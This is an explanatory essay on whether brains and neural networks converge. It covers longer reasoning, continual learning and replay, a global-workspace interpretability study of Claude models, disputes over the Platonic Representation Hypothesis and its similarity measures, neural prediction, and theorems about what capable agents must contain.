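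Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Aryo Gema and colleagues told models that someone has an apple and an orange, added irrelevant details about the probability that the fruits were particular varieties, and asked how many fruits the person has. Claude models became more distracted by such details as they reasoned for longer. Michael Hassid and colleagues (2025) collected several attempts at each question and found that the shortest were up to 34.5% more accurate than the longest. Mistakes may cause some of the extra length, because a model that has gone wrong may write more while it tries to recover.

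The coin test suggests why longer reasoning helps less reliably than more flips. Each flip provides independent information, while further reasoning works on the same information again. Each step of reasoning also depends on earlier ones, so an early mistake can spread. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Alexander Hägele and colleagues report that the longer models reason, the larger the share of their error that comes from inconsistency between attempts rather than from making the same mistake every time.

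Asking a model the same question repeatedly and counting its answers is closer to flipping a coin, and Jaeyeon Lee and colleagues (2025) used Wald's test to decide when to stop asking. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the asking stops when one leads by 8. If the model is right 60% of the time, this rule picks the right answer about 96% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the rule picks the wrong answer about 96% of the time. Repetition can remove errors that the model makes less than half the time, but it makes more frequent errors look more certain.

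### Learning new things and keeping old ones

Learners face another trade-off, between adapting quickly and remembering reliably. Suppose a learner estimates some quantity by moving its estimate a fraction *a* of the way towards each new observation. If the observations scatter around the true value with variance σ², the squared error of the estimate settles at an average of

σ² · *a*/(2 − *a*).

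When the true value changes, a learner with *a* = 0.5 makes up half the difference in one step, but its usual squared error is a third of σ². With *a* = 0.01, the error falls to about 0.5% of σ², but the learner needs 69 steps to make up half the difference.

The problem is worse in a neural network, because the same connections store many different things. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen (1989) trained a network to add one to other numbers and then to add two, and it quickly lost the ability to add one. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

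In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that mammals avoid it with two complementary learning systems. The hippocampus stores individual experiences quickly, and the neocortex learns general patterns slowly. The hippocampus later replays its memories, which lets the neocortex learn new material mixed with old. Like the combination of reflexes and planning, this pairs a fast system with a slow one.

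Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton (1994) found that hippocampal neurons that fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again when it slept, which is called replay. Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues (2009) interrupted the bursts of activity in which replay usually happens, and the rats became worse at learning where to find food. Replay therefore seems to help memory, although this experiment can't show that it does so by preventing new learning from overwriting old learning.

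Machine learning has its own form of replay. In the early 1990s, Long-Ji Lin had learning programs store their experiences and train on them repeatedly, so that they needed fewer trials. In 2015, DeepMind used this method in a program that learned to play 49 Atari games, and described it as biologically inspired. Lin's purpose was practical, so engineers may have arrived at replay largely on their own and noticed the biological parallel later. Other methods were more clearly borrowed from biology. For example, James Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2017) slowed changes to the connections that mattered most for earlier tasks, an idea they took from research on how brains stabilise synapses.

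Most large language models avoid the problem because their connections don't change after training. New information goes into the prompt or into files that the model can search. This resembles having a fast store beside a slow one, except that nothing moves information from the fast store to the slow one. Recent work tries to add that step without causing catastrophic forgetting. Jessy Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, taught a model new facts and then tested it on older ones. Its score on the older facts fell by 89% when they adjusted the whole network, by 71% when they used a common method that trains a small addition to it, and by 11% when they changed only the memory slots specific to the new facts. Idan Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, show a model worked examples in its prompt and then train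 it to respond the same way without them. They report that it learned several skills in turn without losing the earlier ones.

Networks can also lose the ability to learn. When Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues (2024) trained networks on long sequences of tasks, the networks gradually became worse at learning new ones. Regularly resetting a few little-used units prevented this.

Any system that learns in sequence and stores many things in the same adjustable parts faces a conflict between learning new things and keeping old knowledge. How severe the conflict is depends on what the system is made of. Developers can keep exact copies of all their training data and of every earlier version of a network, and can retrain on everything if they have enough time and energy. A brain can't store its experiences in full, so it has a greater need for a way to preserve old knowledge from partial records.

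### Why sharing limits multitasking

Storing many things in the same parts also has an advantage, because practice at one task can help with another. In *Rationalizing constraints on the capacity for cognitive control* (2021), Sebastian Musslick and Jonathan Cohen argue that this advantage explains why people find it hard to do several demanding tasks at once.

Suppose a network receives ten kinds of input, such as colours and written words, and can give ten kinds of response, such as speaking and pointing. Any input can go with any response, so there are 100 possible tasks. If every task has its own internal units, the network needs 100 groups of units and has to learn about colour ten times, though it can name a colour and point to a word at the same time because the two tasks use separate units. If all tasks with the same input share one group, the network needs only ten groups, and what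 it learns about colour in one task is available to the other nine. But the colour units and the word units each connect to both speech and pointing. When both groups are active, each response receives signals from both, so the network has to do one task at a time.

On this account, people can attend to few things at once because their brains favour fast, flexible learning, and mental control prevents clashes by putting tasks in order. The theory also answers part of the objection to resource rationality, because it derives a mental limit from a trade-off instead of assuming the limit.

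The trade-off applies to artificial networks too, but an AI developer can often avoid its consequences by running two copies of a network, one for each task. This uses twice the hardware, and the copies have to coordinate if the tasks affect each other. People can't copy their brains, so the trade-off may limit them much more than it limits AI systems.

### A global workspace in language models

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, also concerns processes that share a limited resource. According to the theory, most of the brain's specialised processes run side by side and unconsciously. Information becomes conscious when it enters the workspace, a small store that broadcasts it to many of these processes.

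Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and its state at each layer is a long list of numbers called an activation. The team calculated how a small change in the activation at one layer affects the final layer, averaged over 1,000 texts:

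*J*<sub>ℓ</sub> = E[∂*h*<sub>final,*t*′</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>ℓ,*t*</sub>].

Here *h*<sub>ℓ,*t*</sub> is the activation at layer ℓ and position *t* in the text, and *t*′ is the same position or a later one. Combining *J*<sub>ℓ</sub> with the model's last step, which turns activations into words, gives a direction in activation space for each word or part of a word in the model's vocabulary. An activation that points along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely to say "spider" now or later, even if it never does. The team uses the name J-space for the activations that combine a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25.

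This method selects information that the model could put into words, so the J-space's effect on what the model reports is unsurprising. The more informative experiments tested whether the same information also has the other functions of a workspace.

One was internal reasoning. To complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model has to represent "spider" without writing the word. When the team replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps produced the answer that matched the new concept 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

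The team also tested whether changing the rest of the activation could change the answer. They split the model's whole representation of each unspoken step into a part inside the J-space, which made up roughly 10–15% of its variance, and a part outside. Swapping the small part changed the answer in 61% of trials, while swapping the much larger remainder changed it in 28%. The 28% fell to 6% when the team prevented the change from spreading into the J-space at later layers. This is strong evidence that the J-space has a special role in answering these questions.

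The evidence for broadcasting is more mixed. If many processes read the same store, replacing "France" with "China" should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent, and it did. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the method may not capture how the model represents them.

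Many abilities don't depend on the J-space. When researchers swapped Spanish for French in the J-space while the model read a Spanish passage, the model named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Removing the ten strongest J-space directions at each position, over a wide range of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but hardly affected multiple-choice questions or judging whether a text was positive or negative. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working. This suggests that written reasoning also helps because the text can hold intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to keep in its J-space.

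The store is also small. About 25 directions are typically active at once, and they account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at once, and new words displaced older ones. Six is close to the number of items people can hold in mind, but the figure depends on how one counts. At any single layer, only one or two of the words were present. When all the words belonged to one category, nearly all 80 members of that category appeared after the first few words. The model could hold two concepts at once, but had difficulty with multi-step arithmetic while holding another concept. Musslick and Cohen's theory would predict this difficulty, though the experiment doesn't show that shared representations caused it.

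Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found everything the theory describes. The models have no obviously separate specialised processors, and information passes through their layers only once, whereas in the brain it circulates in loops. The team takes no position on whether the models have subjective experience.

Outside scrutiny has been limited so far. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. Anthropic also invited comments from the neuroscientists who helped develop the brain version of the theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several rounds of discussion with one of the researchers, during which the report changed partly in response to their questions.

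The finding has two weaknesses as evidence of convergence. Engineers designed these networks so that every layer reads from and writes to the same activation, so part of the broadcasting was built in. The models also learned from text by people, who write down mainly the thoughts they are conscious of, which may have taught the models to organise information similarly. But nobody designed the division between a small store for flexible reasoning and a larger body of automatic processing, and it appeared without the brain's loops. A stronger test would train networks on data without human language, such as the moves of a game, and look for a small shared store with the same functions. If such a store appeared only in networks that had to combine steps in new ways, the task would be a better explanation than the text.

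## Whether neural networks and brains come to represent the world alike

A representation is the pattern of internal activity that a brain or network uses to encode an input. Two systems can encode the world differently even if they organise their processing in similar ways, as people and language models may if both have a global workspace. If they encode it alike, the cause could be the world itself, the data they learned from, or how they are built.

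### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. They named this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In their version, photographs and sentences are shadows of the same world, and a network that becomes good enough at predicting either will learn to represent that world.

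"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on many tasks represented images more alike than those that did well on few. It also compared vision models' representations of Wikipedia pictures with language models' representations of the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its representations resembled a vision model's, although the language models had learned only from text.

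Huh and colleagues suggested three causes for this convergence. A representation that works for one task may fail at another, so a network that has to do many tasks has fewer representations to choose from. Larger networks are also more likely to reach the best solution, while smaller ones stop at different approximations to it. Finally, deep networks tend to favour simple solutions, and there are fewer of these than complicated ones.

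They also described an idealised case in which the convergence would be exact. Suppose a network learns which observations tend to occur together, and gives two observations *a* and *b* the similarity

log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*)*P*(*b*))],

where *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability of meeting both together. If snow and skis occur together ten times as often as they would by chance, their similarity is ln 10, or about 2.3. If every event in the world produced exactly one picture and one sentence, the pictures would occur together in the same proportions as the sentences, so a vision model and a language model would learn identical similarities. Real pictures and sentences don't correspond so neatly. A photograph shows the exact shape of every cloud, which a caption leaves out, and a sentence can describe a legal right that no photograph shows. Huh and colleagues accept that such differences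 limit how far the convergence can go.

### Two measures of agreement

Suppose *n* pictures go through a vision model A and their captions through a language model B. Nearest-neighbour overlap takes each item *i* and finds the *k* other items that A encodes most similarly, *N*<sub>A</sub>(*i*), and the *k* that B encodes most similarly, *N*<sub>B</sub>(*i*). The score is the average share that the two sets have in common:

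overlap = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |*N*<sub>A</sub>(*i*) ∩ *N*<sub>B</sub>(*i*)| / *k*.

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the whole layout. For each model, researchers make an *n* × *n* table *K* of the similarity between every pair of items, and adjust it so that every row and column averages zero. Then

CKA = ⟨*K*<sub>A</sub>, *K*<sub>B</sub>⟩ / (‖*K*<sub>A</sub>‖ ‖*K*<sub>B</sub>‖).

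The top line multiplies matching entries of the two tables and adds up the results, and ‖*K*‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two tables are proportional.

The measures can disagree sharply. Suppose two models each place six photographs along a line.

| Photographs | Positions in model A | Positions in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Two cats | 0 and 1 | 10 and 11 |
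| Two cars | 10 and 11 | 0 and 1 |
| Two trees | 20 and 21 | 20 and 21 |

In both models, each photograph's nearest neighbour is the other photograph of the same kind, so with *k* = 1 the overlap is a perfect 1. But model A puts cars between cats and trees, while model B puts cats between cars and trees, and CKA is only about 0.25.

### Correcting for chance

Neither score is zero for unrelated networks. If A and B had nothing in common, each of A's *k* neighbours would still have a *k*/(*n* − 1) chance of being among B's. For 10 neighbours among 1,000 items, chance overlap is about 0.01, however large the networks are.

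CKA is different, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Its chance level grows with the width of the networks, meaning the number of units in a layer, relative to the number of items. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give an exact formula for the average CKA after randomly re-pairing the items:

√(*D*<sub>A</sub>*D*<sub>B</sub>) / (*n* − 1),

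where *D* is the effective number of dimensions over which a network's activity spreads. With 1,001 items, two unrelated networks that each use 100 dimensions score 0.1 on average, and two that use 400 score 0.4. Wider networks can therefore look more alike without having anything in common. In the comparison that Gröger and colleagues repeated, the widths ranged from about a fifth of the number of items to eight times that number.

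Greater network depth inflates the scores too. Nobody knows in advance which layer of one network should match which layer of another, so researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the best score. Suppose each pair has a 1% chance of reaching some high score by luck. Two networks with 4 layers each have 16 pairs, and if these were independent, there would be a 15% chance that at least one reached that score. With 12 layers each, there are 144 pairs and the chance would be 76%. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, which weakens this effect but doesn't remove it.

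Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by shuffling the items in one model, so that each picture had the wrong caption, and then repeating the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. After many shuffles, they found the threshold τ that chance scores exceed only 5% of the time, and converted each real score *s* to

max(0, (*s* − τ) / (1 − τ)).

A raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17, for example, and anything below the threshold becomes zero.

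They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models and 1,024 captioned pictures. The table shows how strongly each kind of agreement correlated with the language model's ability.

| Measure | Correlation before correction | Correlation after correction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (how well one layout fits the other after rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

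After the correction, CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. Nearest-neighbour overlap still rose, and video models showed the same pattern if they were large enough. As networks grew, they became more similar in which items they placed near each other, but not in how far apart they placed them. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the weaker claim that networks converge on shared neighbourhoods. They named it the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis after Plato's student, who wrote about relations between things.

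The agreement is also modest. Huh and colleagues reported a neighbour overlap of at most about 0.16 between vision and language models. This is well above the chance level of 0.01, but it means the models disagreed about more than four fifths of the neighbours. The researchers left open whether such a score is strong.

### Disputes about what remains

You, Jang and colleagues objected in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026) that Gröger's comparison changed two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. You and colleagues therefore devised a global measure that ignores exact distances. It counts how many links two models' minimum spanning trees share. A minimum spanning tree is the set of *n* − 1 links that connects all *n* items with the least total length.

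After Gröger's correction, this overlap still rose with the models' ability. When You and colleagues also required the shared links to match in length, agreement fell and the rise flattened. The same happened with nearest neighbours. They concluded that networks converge on the relations between items at both scales, but much less on the distances.

Shi and colleagues showed a month later that the tree is less global than it seems. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the models they tested, these links made up about 88% of those shared by two trees, so tree overlap mostly repeats nearest-neighbour overlap with *k* = 1. The other shared links connect separate clusters. In at least 93% of the model pairs, there were more of these than chance would produce, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that the number grows with model size.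 This is evidence that networks share some large-scale structure, but not that they are converging on it.

Shi and colleagues also questioned Gröger's correction of CKA. The correction uses one threshold for the best score among all pairs of layers, and this threshold depends mainly on the layers with the most effective dimensions. Suppose a small model has a best score of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.10, and a large one has a best score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.30. The corrected scores are 0.22 and 0.14, so the large model now scores lower than the small one. In the LLaMA family of language models, the correction similarly changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they instead fixed the layers in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the correction did not change the direction of the trend in any of the four families they studied.

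However, the search for the best layers can't be the whole explanation, because correcting each pair of layers before choosing the best pair also reversed the LLaMA trend, which Shi and colleagues had not expected. They had only three sizes of LLaMA model, too few for a statistically significant trend in either direction. Global convergence is therefore an open question.

Even the evidence about neighbours depends on whether researchers clip extreme values before comparing networks, as Huh and colleagues did. In the middle layers of another model family, BLOOMZ, neighbour overlap and CKA both rose with model size when extreme values were clipped, but fell when they were not.

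Measured agreement also depends on the number of items compared. According to Shi and colleagues, *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeated the comparison with up to a million pictures and found that neighbour overlap falls sharply unless *k* grows with the number of items. In Shi and colleagues' own test with *k* = 10, the typical overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 with 256 pictures to 0.0085 with 16,384. This drop need not mean that the hypothesis fails, because chance overlap fell even faster, from 0.039 to 0.0006, so agreement rose from about twice the chance level to about 14 times. With more pictures, the ten nearest neighbours are also much more alike, so the models have to agree on finer distinctions. Two models may both put dogs near dogs without agreeing on which of a thousand dogs is most like a given one.

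Shi and colleagues also offer a possible reason why networks might rank distances in the same order but differ in the distances themselves. They analysed two simple learners trained on the same pairs of related items but with different objectives. With enough examples, the learners rank all distances in the same order, although one compresses long distances more than the other. In simulations, no pair of learners produced the same full ranking for eight test items after 270 million examples, but 94 of 96 pairs did after 17 billion. For real vision and language models, however, allowing for such compression explained almost none of the difference between their distances that remained after simple rescaling.

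### Shared training data

The networks in all these studies have common sources that could explain much of their agreement. Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, point out that vision models learn from photographs people took of human surroundings, and often have to sort them into categories people named. Language models learn from what people wrote. Someone who captions a photograph of a dog on a beach mentions the dog and the beach, which are probably what the photographer wanted to show. The networks' designs also have common origins, as with the reinvented components Spiro counted.

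In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of data, design and training objective. They gave 162 vision models 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. They broke down each model's table of similarities into 50 dimensions, such as one with high values for animals and another for red things. They scored each dimension on how closely it matched a counterpart in the other models, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match in every model.

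The choice of training data seemed to matter little. Seven models with the same design and objective, but trained on different sets of captioned pictures from the web, had more similar scores than seven models picked at random (*p* = 0.009). Scores did not differ significantly between models trained on a small version of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and models trained on a much larger version.

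These comparisons can't rule out shared data as the cause, because all the data sets were of the same kind. Most large sets of web pictures draw on the same public archive of web pages. But a network trained only on pictures of faces had an average score of 0.056, while networks of the same design trained on varied objects scored just over 0.10. This comparison involved only four networks, but it suggests that the content of the data affects which dimensions a network shares with others.

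### Predicting neurons from networks

Brains did not learn from the internet, so their agreement with networks is harder to explain by shared data. In the usual test, researchers show pictures to a monkey and record neurons in its inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late visual area important for recognising objects. They show the same pictures to a network and fit a weighted sum of its units' activations to each neuron's responses. The score is how well these sums predict the neurons' responses to new pictures.

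In 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that networks that were better at recognising objects also better predicted the responses of neurons in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, although they hadn't been trained on neural data. Later studies found similar results for hearing and language. The layers of a vision network also tend to match the brain's visual areas in order, from early to late. If recognition and neural prediction had continued to improve together, better vision models would have become better models of the brain, as the Platonic hypothesis suggests.

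Vision networks have stopped getting better at predicting neurons' responses. Mineault (2026) reports in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* that networks account for only about half of the variation in the responses of inferior temporal (IT) neurons, and that such scores have stayed similar for ten years. He cites Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), who found that networks with more than about 70% accuracy on ImageNet predict these neurons less well than slightly less accurate networks do. Gokce and Schrimpf (2025) found that training networks on more data kept making their behaviour more like people's but stopped improving their match to neurons.

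Part of the match between neural networks and brains exists before any learning. Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner (2025) tested how well networks with random connections predicted brain recordings from monkeys and people. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image, predicted activity in the visual cortex increasingly well as the team gave them more filters and pooled the results over larger areas. The same changes did little to improve the predictions of other kinds of network.

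Convolutional networks descend from models that engineers based on the visual cortex, so some of their resemblance to brains is borrowed, just as some of the resemblance between bird and mammal brains is inherited. The borrowed design may still be useful, since an object looks much the same wherever it appears in an image. But a trained network's high score for similarity to brains doesn't show that training produced the similarity.

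Untrained networks scored close to chance on Mahner and colleagues' measure. The two results are compatible because the tests measure different things. A fitted weighted sum can pick out a useful combination from thousands of random features, even if that combination has little influence on the network as a whole. Mahner and colleagues did not fit a weighted sum, and looked only at the dimensions that best explained which pictures a network represented as similar.

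### Predicting networks from neurons

Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar (2026) reversed the usual test and tried to predict a network's units from neurons in monkeys, which worked much less well. Many units had responses that no weighted sum of the recorded neurons could predict, even in networks that predicted the neurons well. The researchers found no such gap between the two directions when they predicted one monkey's neurons from another's, so the method doesn't always produce one.

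The usual test can't detect these extra units, because a fit can give them no weight. A network could contain everything in IT and ten times as much besides, and still get a perfect score. Mineault suggests that many of the extra features are brittle, so they help with the training pictures but fail when an image changes slightly. In support, he notes that Muzellec and Kar found the problem was smaller in networks trained to resist deliberately misleading changes to images.

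The recordings cover far fewer neurons than a network has units, which might also make units hard to predict. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, kept the same 168 recording sites but trained the network with a penalty for spreading its activity evenly over many dimensions. The share of its units' variation that the neurons could explain rose from 12% to 29%, while the network became somewhat worse at predicting the neurons. The number of recording sites therefore can't explain all of the gap.

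This doesn't show that the network became more like a brain, because a network with fewer effective dimensions is easier to predict from almost anything. The gain was also largest when activity was concentrated in fewer dimensions than researchers have found in mouse visual cortex. Kostousov and colleagues showed that training can change the gap, but they tested only one kind of network.

### A shared core

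Despite these differences, networks and brains share some dimensions. Zirui Chen and Michael Bonner (2025) found a small set that many networks share with each other and with the human visual cortex. Mahner and colleagues found that models with more widely shared dimensions were better at predicting the activity of IT neurons in monkeys (*r* = 0.74) and people's choices of the odd one out among three objects (*r* = 0.76).

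They also split each model's dimensions into a more shared half and a less shared half. The more shared half matched people's choice of the odd one out slightly more often than the less shared half did, 42% of the time compared with 37%. Guessing would match 33% of the time.

Volunteers looked at the pictures that scored highest on each dimension and judged what the pictures had in common. They judged that 80% of the most widely shared dimensions grouped objects by meaning, either alone or together with appearance. They could find no pattern in 78% of the least shared dimensions.

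No dimension came close to being universal. The highest score was 0.54, compared with a typical 0.84 when the team repeated the breakdown into dimensions on a single model. Neither more accurate models (ρ = −0.04) nor larger ones had more widely shared dimensions. This fits poorly with the Platonic hypothesis, which predicts that networks become more alike as they improve. Huh and colleagues found such a trend among vision models, but they measured similarity by neighbour overlap and ranked the models by their success on a wider range of tasks.

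Mineault thinks that a small shared core can exist alongside many dimensions that only one network has. Measures such as the one Chen and Bonner used give most weight to dimensions on which pictures vary a lot, so they would barely detect the many minor ones. Muzellec and Kar's test counts every unit equally, so the minor dimensions lower its score. This probably explains much of the conflict, but not all of it. Among the 50 main dimensions that Mahner and colleagues extracted from each model, the less shared ones contributed as much to that model's similarities as the more shared ones.

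### Hard tasks with few solutions

Neural networks and brains may represent some things alike because difficult tasks have few good solutions. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins (2024) called this the contravariance principle, because the variety of solutions falls as the task becomes harder. Many different networks can tell black images from white ones, but far fewer can recognise thousands of objects from any angle. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) expressed part of this idea mathematically in *Contravariance Theory*.

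They distinguish weak from strong alignment. Two layers are weakly aligned if weighted sums of the activity in one layer give the activity in the other. They are strongly aligned if individual units match one to one, apart from a change of scale. The tests on monkeys check for something close to weak alignment, although real matches are only approximate.

In many networks, each unit adds up its inputs to get a number *z* and outputs max(0, *z*). The output is zero while *z* is negative and then rises in a straight line, so its graph bends at zero. Weighted sums can stretch or combine straight lines, but they can't remove a bend. If two networks are weakly aligned both before and after this step, their bends must therefore occur at the same inputs, so their units must match.

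This applies only to units that the task uses, meaning that the inputs fall on both sides of the bend and the next layer responds to the difference. Let *m* be the smallest number of such units in a layer with which any network of that design can do the task, and let *d* be the number of units the layer has. Then

share of units that match ≥ *m*/*d*.

If a task needs at least 80 units and the layer has 100, at least 80% of the layer's units must match. If the task needs only 10, the theorem guarantees only 10%. Yamins and Nayebi use *m* to measure how hard the task is.

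A further theorem shows that if two minimal networks match at a late layer, they almost always match at the earlier layers too. Minimal roughly means that no unit duplicates what others do. If the earlier layers differed, each later layer would amplify the differences until the networks no longer matched at the end. Both theorems also have versions for approximate matches. On this basis, Yamins and Nayebi write that convergence between brains and networks is probably "mathematically inevitable" for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks.

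The assumptions are demanding, and Yamins and Nayebi leave it to future work to establish whether brains and trained networks are minimal and whether learning avoids the rare networks for which the proof fails. Engineers can usually remove many units from a trained network with little loss in performance. Muzellec and Kar also couldn't predict some units from neurons, which suggests that networks contain much that monkeys don't need for object recognition. The guarantee weakens as *d* grows relative to *m*.

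The theorems also assume a match in the late layers and derive a closer one from it. That assumption is easy to justify for two image classifiers trained on the same labels, because they should give similar outputs. But a monkey uses its vision to find fruit, recognise other monkeys and avoid snakes, not to label photographs, and nobody has shown that its brain and a classifier share a final layer from which the match could extend back to earlier ones.

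The theory helps explain why measures give different results. If one network contains three copies of a unit and another contains only one, both can compute the same things, but their CKA may be low because it counts the unit three times in the first network. Yamins and Nayebi propose removing such redundancy before comparing networks, which could eliminate some of the apparent failure to converge globally.

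### Overlapping constraints

Bosch and colleagues offer a different explanation for the same agreement, the Umwelt Representation Hypothesis. It holds that a system's representations depend on its senses, body, goals, data and resources, and that two systems represent things alike to the extent that these overlap. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used "Umwelt" for the part of the world that an animal can sense and that matters to it. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people can't see, but they don't see red.

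On this view, there is no single best representation of the world for everything to converge on. An animal fleeing a predator can be better off with a blurry image, because a high-resolution one may take too long to process. A network that identifies dog breeds and one that finds tumours pick out different features, but neither is a worse model of the world. Current networks resemble people because both have a human Umwelt, the world as humans perceive it.

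Bosch and colleagues argue that the two views differ most in how they explain disagreement. If there were one best representation, departures from it should be errors, and different systems should make unrelated errors. But many differences are systematic. For example, ordinary image classifiers rely more on texture and less on shape than people do. Animals' senses also differ in ways that suit how they live.

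This is good evidence that existing systems do not all share one representation. It is weaker evidence that they would not share one if they had enough capacity and varied enough data, because bees have had neither. Bosch and colleagues expect that a bee with a larger brain and more data would still not see as people do, because it would still have a bee's body and needs, but they present this as a judgement, not a result.

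Like Dittrich and Kinne's shared frontier, their hypothesis can explain any agreement after the fact unless researchers first measure how much the systems' constraints overlap. It can even explain universal representations as the result of constraints that all systems share.

### Results that would decide between them

Contravariance and the Umwelt hypothesis partly concern different situations. Contravariance compares systems that solve the same hard task, and a task is one of the constraints that make up an Umwelt. A bat and a bird could each have few good solutions, and those solutions could still differ. The disagreement is over whether the brains and networks that researchers compare have the same task and, if they do, how much the other constraints matter.

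Existing results fit both accounts. Mahner and colleagues compared 25 networks that had the same design and training images but different tasks. The networks that classified objects or scenes had the largest number of widely shared dimensions, and one that removed noise from images had the fewest. Classification may force a network to use more of its units, or it may be closer to what people care about. Nobody measured *m* for these tasks, or how much each task overlaps with human goals.

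To test the contravariance principle, researchers could keep the images and the design fixed, make the task harder in steps, and remove redundant units from the trained networks. If the principle is right, independently trained networks should vary less as the task gets harder, the share of matching units should rise with *m*/*d*, and removing redundant units should narrow the gap that Muzellec and Kar found. If hard tasks still produced many different minimal networks, the principle would be wrong or would hold only for tasks much harder than those tested.

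Yamins and Nayebi predict that, among networks that perform well, scores from weighted sums will follow behaviour more closely than CKA does. An earlier study found the opposite, but many of its networks had random filters and performed poorly, so a comparison restricted to networks that perform well would be more informative.

The Umwelt hypothesis would gain support if alignment formed clusters that were predictable from senses, data and goals and stayed distinct as networks grew. A network trained on a bat's echoes to catch moths should become more like a bat's brain than like an image classifier, even if the two networks' tasks were equally hard. If larger versions of such networks instead became steadily more like vision and language models, after correction for chance, that would favour the Platonic hypothesis, because shared human pictures, captions or categories could not explain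 the similarity.

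## What theorems say a capable agent must contain

One way to predict what future agents will be like is to compare existing brains and networks. Another is to prove that any agent with a given ability must have a particular feature. If the proof doesn't depend on whether the agent is made of neurons or silicon, the result applies to both, and nobody has to find several independent cases first.

In *Selection Theorems* (2021), John Wentworth gives that name to results about which kinds of agent a search process, such as natural selection or training, will favour across a broad class of environments. One family, the coherence theorems, concerns how agents bet. Under their assumptions, if an agent's choices don't amount to maximising expected utility, another strategy would do better, so selection should favour it. Wentworth also suggests looking for theorems that explain biological patterns,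 such as the fact that animals fixed in one place don't usually evolve brains.

A proof that the best agents have a feature doesn't guarantee that a search will find those agents, just as most of Lenski's populations never evolved citrate use. The theorems' assumptions may also not fit real systems. One reader of Wentworth's post objected that the coherence theorems assume fixed preferences that rank every pair of options, which doesn't describe people well. The reader also objected that a language model trained only to predict text may not be an agent at all.

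### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970) argued in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* that a brain can regulate its owner's survival successfully and efficiently only if it learns by forming models of its environment.

Their proof supports much less than this. Let *S* be the state of a system, *R* the regulator's response, and *Z* the outcome, which *S* and *R* determine together. The best regulator is the one that minimises the entropy of the outcome,

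*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*),

which means that it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. Suppose such a regulator sometimes responded to the same state in two ways that led to different outcomes. Shifting some probability towards the more common outcome would lower the entropy, so the regulator couldn't have been the best. All its responses to a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and the simplest regulator of this kind always responds to the same state in the same way. Its response is then a function of the state, and Conant and Ashby call this function a model.

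But a function can give the same output for every input. If a closed door keeps a cellar at 12°C in every season, the simplest regulator keeps the door closed all year. By Conant and Ashby's definition, this regulator is a model of the weather, although it contains no information about it. An outcome can also be predictable without being good. If a heater always brought a bedroom to exactly 50°C, the temperature would have zero entropy. Conant and Ashby accept that some equally good regulators are not models, and describe these as unnecessarily complex. In *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), Wentworth adds that a regulator can behave as if it had first worked out the state of the system, even if it never does so internally.

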